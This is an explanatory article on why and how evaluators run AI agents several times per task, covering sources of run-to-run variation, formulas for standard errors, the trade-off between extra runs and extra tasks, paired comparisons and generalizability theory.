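# Repeated runs per task in evaluations of AI agents

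## What does it mean to run an agent several times on each task, and why do it?

An AI agent is a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let the model act on a computer as well as write text. The agent receives a goal, then runs commands, reads their output and chooses its next step until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent, because better tools or prompts can turn a failure into a success.

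Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has written instructions, an environment for the agent to work in (often an isolated virtual machine), and a scorer that checks the outcome. In a cybersecurity benchmark, the task may be to break into a practice server and retrieve a secret string of text. The scorer, usually a short program, compares the string the agent submits with the correct one and returns a pass or a fail.

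A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. The evaluator resets the environment before each run, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier ones. Researchers also call a run a trial, an attempt or a seed. In machine learning, a seed is the number that starts a random number generator, but evaluators use the word loosely for any independent repeat.

An agent that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next, so evaluators commonly run each task several times, often three to five. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports average success rates over five attempts at each of 70 "narrow" cybersecurity tasks, which cover skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The AI company Turing (2026) tested six model configurations on the 200 tasks in its CyberStrike benchmark, with three independent runs per task for each configuration,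 for a total of 3,600 runs.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of results from the evaluation organisation METR, describes the usual table of results, which has one row per run and lists the AI, the task, the run number and whether the run succeeded. METR's rows also include the time a skilled human needs for the task, and software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times from model results, also notes that METR reports repeated trials for each pairing of a model with a task. Such a pairing, together with all its runs, is an agent-task pair.

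### A small example

The table below is invented. One agent attempts three tasks, five times each.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken script | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| Set up a mail server | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 60% |
| Find a flaw in a program | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | 40% |
| Score across the three tasks | 67% | 33% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

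The benchmark score is the average over all fifteen runs. The agent passed ten of them, so it scores 67%. An evaluator who ran each task only once would have reported 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on which column they got, even though the agent and the tasks are the same in each.

For the task in each row, the agent has a success probability, which is the share of runs it would pass if it repeated the task indefinitely under the same conditions. Nobody can observe this probability directly, and the shares in the last column are rough estimates of it. Five passes out of five do not prove that the agent always repairs the script, because an agent with a 90% success probability would also pass all five runs more than half the time.

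Results differ between cells of the table for two reasons, and statisticians measure each with a variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Between-task variance is the variance of the agent's success probability across tasks. The agent finds the script easy and the flaw hard, and more runs would not change that. Within-task variance is the variance of outcomes across runs of the same agent on the same task. It is zero when the agent always passes or always fails, and highest when the agent passes half the time. The script row has no within-task variance, and the other two rows are close to the maximum.

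An AISI test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, shows within-task variance. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and that it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. If an evaluator had run only one of those attempts, chosen at random, there would have been a 70% chance of failure, and the evaluator would then probably have recorded that no model could yet finish the attack. AISI also counted the steps completed, which averaged 22 out of 32 for this model. Such partial scores keep some of the information that a pass/fail result loses.

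To repeat a run under the same conditions, the evaluator has to keep the model, scaffold, prompts and limits the same, and decide on the repeat before seeing the result. Suppose that, after run 1 in the table, the evaluator retries only the failed task until it passes. The flaw-finding task fails again in run 2 and passes in run 3, so the score rises from 67% to 100%. The mail server task still counts as a pass from run 1, although the agent would have failed it in run 2. Retrying only failed tasks can raise a score but not lower it, so evaluators should not count these retries as repeats.

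### What evaluators want from the repeats

The first reason to repeat runs is to get a more precise estimate. Luck raises or lowers the score on each run, but these effects tend to cancel out over several runs. The average of the five columns in the table is therefore a more reliable estimate of the agent's true score on these three tasks than any one column. Repeated runs also improve precision when researchers fit a statistical curve to the results to estimate an agent's ability.

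Repeated runs also show whether an agent behaves consistently. Imagine a second agent that repairs the script and sets up the mail server on every run but never finds the flaw. It also passes ten of its fifteen runs, so the two agents tie on the leaderboard at 67%. A company that needs an agent to set up mail servers would prefer the second, which succeeded in all five runs, while the first failed twice. Someone worried about what an agent might do if a user keeps trying would care more that only the first agent ever finds the flaw.

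Evaluators can use the same runs to get a precise score or to study consistency. For a precise score, they pool the runs and treat within-task variance as noise to average away. To study consistency, they compare the runs in each row with one another, and the within-task variance is what they want to measure. Passes could move from one row of the table to another without changing the score, so a buyer can't judge consistency from a published score of 67%, however many runs went into it. The buyer would need the outcome of each run, or at least the number of passes on each task.

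Someone who only wants a more precise benchmark score can spend the same money on new tasks instead of repeated runs, and this may work better. Measuring consistency, however, requires running at least some tasks two or more times, because one run per task can't show whether the agent would do the same thing twice, no matter how many tasks there are.

### From single runs to "3–5 seeds"

Sean Peters's *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (July 2025) explicitly states the three-to-five practice and gives a reason for it. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work himself, used METR's method to estimate how long a cyberattack task AI models could complete. The method measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it, then fits a curve to each model's passes and failures. The task length at which the model's chance of success is one half is its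 50% time horizon. The curve is a form of item response model, which predicts the chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty.

The study covered five benchmarks, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. It estimated the horizon of the best models at six minutes. Each model attempted each task only once, to control cost. Peters listed the single attempt among the study's limitations because chance variation in a model's output could shift its success rate.

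Running each task only once made one result especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small and cheap model, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters went through the logs and found no obvious fault in the grading or the environments, only that o4-mini had solved a few more tasks. Peters thought statistical noise was the most likely explanation. But o4-mini may have had a real advantage, since small models sometimes lead on technical benchmarks, and one attempt per task provides little evidence for deciding between the two explanations. Repeated runs could have ruled out run-to-run luck if o4-mini had kept passing the tasks in question while o3 kept failing them. Even then, the choice of tasks might have favored o4-mini, and another set of benchmarks might have suited o3 better.

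In November 2025 Peters and Jack Payne announced an extension of the study, led by Payne. They listed single-shot evaluation among the "clear limitations" of the earlier work, along with time estimates that leaned on AI assistance and a heavy reliance on capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden string. To reduce variance in the item response fits, they proposed "3–5 seeds per task-model pair". They did not mention measuring consistency, although the same runs could be used for that, and they gave no calculation for the number of seeds. The extra runs would share a budget with other improvements, including testing more models ("as many others as budget allows") and paying a security expert to estimate task times.

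According to Manifund's *What this grant produced*, a report on one of the grants behind the extension, the funding led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia, and to a research note on offensive cyber time horizons that used ten professional security practitioners as the human comparison. Clark (2026) summarised the published study in the April issue *Import AI 452*. The study drew on seven benchmarks, including CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which Peters and Payne had planned to add to bring in real vulnerabilities. Clark lists fifteen models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both 2026), and gives time horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours for the last two.

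It is less clear how many runs those figures are based on. Neither Clark nor The Decoder, in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, gives the number of runs per task or a measure of agreement between runs. Miller (2026), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, the outline of a conference talk by a collaborator of Peters and Payne, describes a comparison of humans and models over tasks of increasing length but also doesn't mention repeated runs. The November announcement is therefore good evidence of how many runs two practitioners thought adequate before they began, but not of how many the team made. Anyone citing the Lyptus horizons as averages over three to five runs would need to check that against the data Lyptus has released on GitHub and Hugging Face.

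The study's size shows why an evaluator would hesitate to add runs. It has 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. If fifteen models each attempt every task once, that makes 4,365 runs. Three attempts per task make 13,095 runs and five make 21,825, and a single run on the longer tasks can use millions of tokens.

An evaluator could instead use those tokens for one longer run. When the Lyptus researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Five runs capped at two million tokens each use at most ten million in total, the same as the budget for one long run. The five runs show how consistent the agent is within the smaller budget, while the long run shows what it can do with more tokens. The long run can't replace a repeat of the short ones, because the larger budget changes the conditions and therefore the probability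 of success.

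## Why does the same agent pass a task on one run and fail it on the next?

Chance can affect nearly all of the many steps in a run. The model picks each word partly at random, and the server hosting it rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run. A website may load slowly, or a second model playing the customer may word its request differently. Most of these differences don't affect the result, but a few change what the agent does next and therefore the rest of the run.

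### Token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. A token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the vocabulary, where T is the temperature.

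*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent receives a refund request and has four possible first moves, each simplified to a single token.

| First move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
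| Deny the request | -1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would escalate the case in about one run in five, even though looking up the order always has the highest score.

The draws come from a random number generator, so an evaluator who controls the whole system can replay a run exactly by reusing its seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only a best effort to reproduce the output, because the systems behind the service can change.

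### Rounding errors at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, a method known as greedy decoding. Even so, the same prompt often produces different text on different runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. A model computes its scores through an enormous number of such additions. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the software chooses the order of the additions according to the shape of the calculation. A request can therefore get slightly different scores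 depending on which other requests arrive with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, names changing server load, and therefore changing batch size, as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0.

A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word.

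Researchers ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so 9 points is less than three questions. On the larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers the variation nearly disappeared, but 32-bit calculation needs more computing resources, and customers of commercial services usually can't choose it.

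Changing the batch doesn't always change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt with greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output first differed at token 58 from the output of running the prompt alone. The outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo output.

### Tools and environments

An agent's result also depends on what its tools return. A search engine may rank pages differently from one day to the next, and a database may have new rows. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes, so evaluators who want to keep the environment fixed have to use snapshots or recorded responses.

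An agent's results can vary between runs even in a fully controlled environment. *ContractBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which information expires or a tool limits how often the agent can call it. The environment has a simulated clock and seeded randomness, and every model runs at temperature 0. Three runs of the same model still disagreed on some tasks. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks in which the agent had to make close decisions about timing, while the other 25 gave almost the same result every time. Since the clock and the environment are fixed, the most likely cause is rounding differences at the model's provider. A small change in when the agent acts can then push it past a deadline.

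### Simulated users and model judges

In some benchmarks, the agent has to talk to a customer played by a second language model. This adds another source of randomness, even when the agent runs at temperature 0. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) follows the usual settings of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated user at 0.7.

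The simulated user can also make mistakes that no agent could overcome, such as giving a wrong order number, and the resulting failures don't reflect the agent's ability. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), annotators read conversations and found user error rates of 40% in the retail tasks and 47% in the airline tasks. Errors serious enough to prevent the agent from finishing occurred at rates of 12% and 13%. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, only 4 of 194 conversations contained an error that serious.

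A language model may also grade the result, and it can grade the same work differently each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, measures this variation separately. Three complete reruns gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Grading one fixed set of runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, respectively, so grading alone produced about as much spread as a complete rerun. Kimi's higher figure for grading alone probably reflects how roughly three repeats estimate a standard deviation, since complete reruns should vary at least as much if they were also graded afresh.

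### Timeouts and machine resources

A run can also fail because of the computer it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), as many as 6% of tasks failed at first because of errors in the containers (the isolated environments in which the agent works), and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. The system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have passed.

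Time limits work in a similar way, because a slow response from the model's provider uses up minutes the agent needed for its last few steps. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the service, but didn't measure the effect formally.

### How one early difference spreads

A different token can change the command an agent runs, and then everything the agent reads afterwards may differ too, whereas in an ordinary chat it may change only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but the agent receives a different list of customers and bases all its later work on it.

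*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of this process in coding agents. It tested six agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the agent repairs the code and automated tests check the repair. The six agents combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. Each agent ran ten times per task at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0. This produced 60,000 trajectories, which are full records of what the agent wrote and what its tools returned.

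A researcher who runs each task once gets one of ten possible scores for each configuration. The highest and lowest of the ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest gap, from 60.6% to 66.6%, or 30 tasks. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run per task, and a lucky run could produce a gain of that size with no change to the agent.

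Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the agents' scores repeatable. The abstract gives standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0", but this is true of only some configurations. Across the six agents, standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and from 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 for four agents and the same for two, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

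Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to make DeepSWE-preview's results repeatable would have measured a much weaker agent and still needed repeated runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), so greedy decoding delayed it by only about fifty tokens.

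Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task, which was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, steps through pages of results. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and found the right place to work, but put its new code in the wrong position and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

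In this pair, a trivial difference in wording came before opposite results, but that doesn't prove the wording decided the outcome, because the runs could have diverged at many later points. To test whether the wording mattered, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from token 94 with each wording and compare the pass rates.

Early differences are also far more common than different outcomes. At its recommended temperature on nano-agent, Devstral-2 would pass all five runs on 49.1% of the tasks and at least one on 76.2%. All five runs would therefore end the same way on about 73% of the tasks, even though their texts diverge almost immediately. Most paths through an easy task lead to a pass, and most through a very hard one lead to a failure. Early differences can change the outcome on the tasks in between, which made up 27% for this agent and 37% for DeepSWE-preview on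 R2E-Gym.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and choosing the number of runs from the size of the improvement the researcher hopes to detect. They also advise reporting the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds, and the chance that all of them do, beside the average score. For the number of runs they use a standard formula:

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

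Here n is the number of runs per task for each of the two agents, σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes two runs, 2 points takes nine, and 1 point takes 36. These counts apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. On a smaller benchmark, the score varies more from run to run, so the researcher needs more runs. The counts account only for variation between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

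### The same agent at 0.80 and 0.10

An overall score on 500 tasks doesn't show how much the result on a single task can vary between runs, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual tasks. It has 106 office tasks in 23 real web applications. Most of the tasks take more than a hundred steps, and agents get partial credit for each checkpoint they reach. In one task, the agent has to approve an employee's expense claim, record the bill and payment in an accounting program, and log the work in a third application. Three models attempted this task three times each.

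| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would rank Qwen far above Gemini, and one who saw only the third would reverse the order. On another task, about a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679.

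Shi and colleagues rule out the environment as a cause because they reset every application to the same state before each run. The reset excludes leftovers from earlier runs, but it doesn't control how quickly pages load or how the provider's server batches requests. They attribute the different outcomes to "bifurcation", in which a small difference in sampling sends the agent down one path or another at certain points, such as an unclear form field. An agent that spends fifty steps on a form it can't operate may have too few left to finish the task. This explanation fits the cases they describe, but they didn't test it by restarting runs from those points. They also picked the tasks as illustrations, so the typical difference between runs is probably smaller.

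### Random variation and constant shifts

Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a condition that pushes every run the same way.

Anthropic measured such a shift on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The company ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. If resources made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

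As the memory limit rose from the strict setting to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the runs that the strict limit had cut short would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

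One task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. An agent that always installs the packages will fail every run under the strict limit. If an agent only sometimes installs them, its random choice of method determines whether it passes, so the memory limit affects both the average result and the variation between runs.

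The effect of extra memory on scores depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. It advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the agents ran under matching, documented conditions.

The choice of simulated user can also cause a constant shift in scores. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent averaged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where changing the user model gave standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on the two measures, and *BizAgentBench* (2026) also found only a small spread. An evaluator can't tell whether the effect is large or small without trying at least two simulated users.

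The table shows what an ordinary rerun changes and what it leaves in place.

| Source | Changes on a rerun | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draws, unless the evaluator reuses the seed | The temperature |
| Rounding | The batch, which depends on server load | The number format and usually the type of chip |
| Tools and environment | Response times, live pages and live data | Files and databases that the evaluator resets |
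| Simulated user | The wording and mistakes in each conversation | The model playing the user, with its usual habits |
| Model as judge | Verdicts on borderline work | The grading instructions and any steady bias |
| Time and resources | Brief delays and spikes in memory use | The limits |

Extra runs average out the effects of the items in the middle column. To measure the effects of the conditions in the last column, the evaluator has to change them on purpose, as Anthropic did with memory. Some items in the middle column change only slowly, so runs launched together may all fall in the same busy hour and have more similar results than runs from different days. Anthropic therefore suggests spreading runs of public coding benchmarks across different times of day and several days.

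## Does a benchmark score gain more from extra runs or from extra tasks?

Suppose an evaluator has run an agent once on each of 100 tasks and can do 200 more runs. They could run the agent twice more on each task, or once on each of 200 new tasks. If they want the score to describe tasks of this kind in general, the new tasks improve it more, often much more. Extra runs on the original 100 tasks are much more useful if the evaluator cares only about those tasks or wants to compare two agents on them.

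### The variance of a mean score

Take N tasks with R runs each. On a task with success probability p, the result of one run (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) has variance p(1 - p). Averaging R independent runs divides this by R. The agent's success probability also differs from task to task, so the score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Write B for the between-task variance and W for the within-task variance averaged over all tasks. By the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, the average of R runs on a randomly chosen task has variance B + W/R. The benchmark score is the mean of N such averages. If the tasks are independent of one another, this divides the variance by N:

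variance of the score = B/N + W/(N × R)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the agent's true average over all tasks of that kind. Doubling the number of tasks halves both terms, but doubling the runs per task halves only the second, so extra runs can't reduce the variance below B/N.

For pass/fail tasks, the variance between tasks (B) and the variance within tasks (W) always add up to m(1 - m), where m is the agent's average success probability. An agent that averages 50% has a total variance of 0.25. If it nearly always gets the same result on a given task, almost all of that variance lies between tasks, and repeats help little. Repeats help more when results vary a lot from run to run, because more of the variance then lies within tasks.

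*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, Anthropic, 2024) applies this split to language model benchmarks and concludes that further runs barely change the standard error once W/R is much smaller than B. Miller's example assumes p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

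### An example based on GPT-5

A real agent can be more consistent than that. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are near the limit of GPT-5's ability, since its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

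A simple model gives the three groups success probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.5. The squared distances from that average are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so B, their mean, is 1/6. The values of p(1 - p) are 0, 0 and 0.25, so W, their mean, is 1/12. Miller's example has these values swapped, with B at 1/12 and W at 1/6. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a benchmark of 100 tasks.

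| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, GPT-5 pattern | Standard error, Miller's even spread | Tasks run once that would match the GPT-5 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 129 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 136 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.1 | 2.9 | 150 |

With the GPT-5 pattern, four extra runs on every task lower the error by only 0.7 points. The evaluator would get the same precision by adding 36 tasks and running every task once. Using all 500 runs on 500 different tasks would lower the error to 2.2 points.

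The model simplifies the real pattern in two ways. First, a perfect record over a few runs (METR now launches six per task) does not prove that p is 1. If the "always" and "never" groups had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the error at five runs would be 4.0 points instead of 4.3. Second, the tasks with mixed results can't all have a probability of exactly 0.5. If their probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error would be 4.5 points. With either correction, five runs per task are still much less useful than five times as many tasks.

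An evaluator can also greatly overstate the benefit of repeats by treating 500 results from 100 tasks as 500 independent observations. In the GPT-5 example, this mistake, which Miller warns against, gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 4.3. The correct method is to average the runs of each task first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 task averages.

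For a similar reason, extra tasks can add less precision than expected if they resemble one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A cybersecurity benchmark that added 100 variations on the same vulnerable web server would gain much less precision than the formula predicts for 100 independent tasks.

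### When repeats are the better purchase

A new task usually costs more than a repeat, because someone has to write it, test it and often pay a human expert to attempt it. Suppose making one task costs as much as c runs. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest standard error is

R = √(c × W/B)

With the GPT-5 pattern, W/B is one half, so three runs per task are the best choice if making a task costs as much as 18 runs, and five are best if it costs as much as 50. With Miller's even spread, W/B is 2, so three runs are best if a task costs as much as 4.5 runs, and five if it costs as much as 12.5. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which raises the cost of each task, so several runs per task may be good value there.

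If the tasks already exist, c is zero, and the evaluator should run as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. For example, an evaluator with 300 runs to spend on a 300-task benchmark should run every task once rather than 100 tasks three times each.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

The standard errors so far treat the 100 tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks. If the evaluator wants to know only how the agent does on these 100, the between-task term disappears, because every rerun uses the same tasks, and only W/(N × R) remains. In the GPT-5 example, the standard error is then 2.9 points with one run, 1.7 with three and 1.3 with five, and more runs would keep shrinking it toward zero.

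The same 500 runs therefore give a 50% pass rate with a standard error of 1.3 points if the claim is about these 100 tasks, but 4.3 points if it is about tasks like these in general.

In the Meta study *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) argues that evaluators usually want the broader claim. Exceptions include a list of important unsolved problems and a driving theory test whose questions are public. A company that wants to know whether an agent can break into its twelve servers is in a similar position, because it cares only about those servers.

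Wang also gives an example in which scores don't vary between runs. One model always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another always answers 52. Rerunning the test would give the same gap every time. But a different draw of 100 questions would typically change either model's total by about five, so the test doesn't show that the second model is better.

Published error bars often cover only the narrower claim. The standard deviation of scores across several runs of a whole benchmark measures how much the score varies by chance on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found such standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. For an agent that scores 60% on 500 independent tasks in a single run, the standard error for the broader claim is 2.2 points.

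Lowering the temperature can make the broader claim less precise. Miller considers true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token, again with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes when p is above 0.5 and always fails when p is below. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions, the standard error is then 5.0 points no matter how many times each question is repeated, while repeats at the original temperature could reduce it towards 2.9.

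### Two agents on the same tasks

People often read a benchmark to find out which of two agents is better. If both agents attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. The evaluator can subtract one agent's average from the other's on each task, then calculate the standard error from those differences. With R runs per task for each agent, the variance of the gap is

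(B₁ + B₂ - 2C)/N + (W₁ + W₂)/(N × R)

The subscripts refer to the two agents. C is the covariance of their success probabilities, which is large when the same tasks are easy or hard for both. It reduces the between-task term. The within-task variances still add up, because the random variation in one agent's runs is independent of the other's.

If the two agents have the same between-task variance, the between-task term shrinks by a proportion equal to the correlation between their success probabilities. Miller says a correlation of 0.5 reduces the term by a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half. If both agents follow the GPT-5 pattern, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors of the gap, in percentage points, are as follows.

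| Design | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own 100 tasks | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Both agents have the same 100 tasks | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Five runs per task reduce the error by about a third when the agents share their tasks, compared with about a seventh when they don't. New tasks still reduce the error more per run. With 500 shared tasks and one run of each, the error would be 2.2 points. But the difference between repeating tasks and adding new ones is much smaller here than it was for a single score.

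Miller recommended averaging over repeated runs but didn't measure how much it helps on real benchmarks. Wang measured this using more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings, and found that the within-task part of the error in a paired comparison was typically larger than the between-task part. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, a comparison of two models scoring near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers it to about 4 points, and using both lowers it to between 1 and 2.

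Repeats help most when the models being compared are nearly identical. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that began from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model. The between-task part of the standard error was about a sixth of the within-task part. With one result per task, the gap between the training runs was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Consecutive checkpoints are slightly different models, so these are not pure repeats. For finished agents on the same benchmark, Wang had only one result per task and could not separate the two parts of the standard error.

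Those single results did support the rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of a single score when each model has one run per task. The example above fits this rule, with standard errors of 4.8 points for the gap and 5.0 for one agent's score.

### Generalizability theory

Researchers use generalizability theory to judge how well a leaderboard's ranking of agents would hold up under a different test. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book about measuring people, but the method works for any table of test results. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies it to AI models and splits the variance of individual pass/fail results into four parts.

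| Part | Meaning | How to reduce its effect on a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (A) | Some agents pass more often overall | No reduction needed, since the ranking is meant to show this |
| Tasks | Some tasks are harder for every agent | Give all agents the same tasks |
| Interaction (I) | An agent is unusually good or bad at a particular task | Add tasks |
| Runs (W) | The same agent passes or fails the same task by luck | Add tasks or runs |

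For a single agent, the task and interaction parts together make up the between-task variance.

With only one run for each agent on each task, an evaluator can't separate the interaction from luck. If a strong agent fails a task that weaker agents pass, it may have a real weakness there or may have had a bad run. Stanford AIMS Lab gives this as the statistical reason for repeating trials. An evaluator who plans to spend most of the budget on new tasks therefore still needs some repeats to estimate W.

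Once they have estimated the parts, in what the theory calls a G-study, evaluators can predict how well a planned test would rank the agents, in a D-study. The usual measure is a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1. If all agents attempt the same N tasks, R times each, it is

reliability = A / (A + I/N + W/(N × R))

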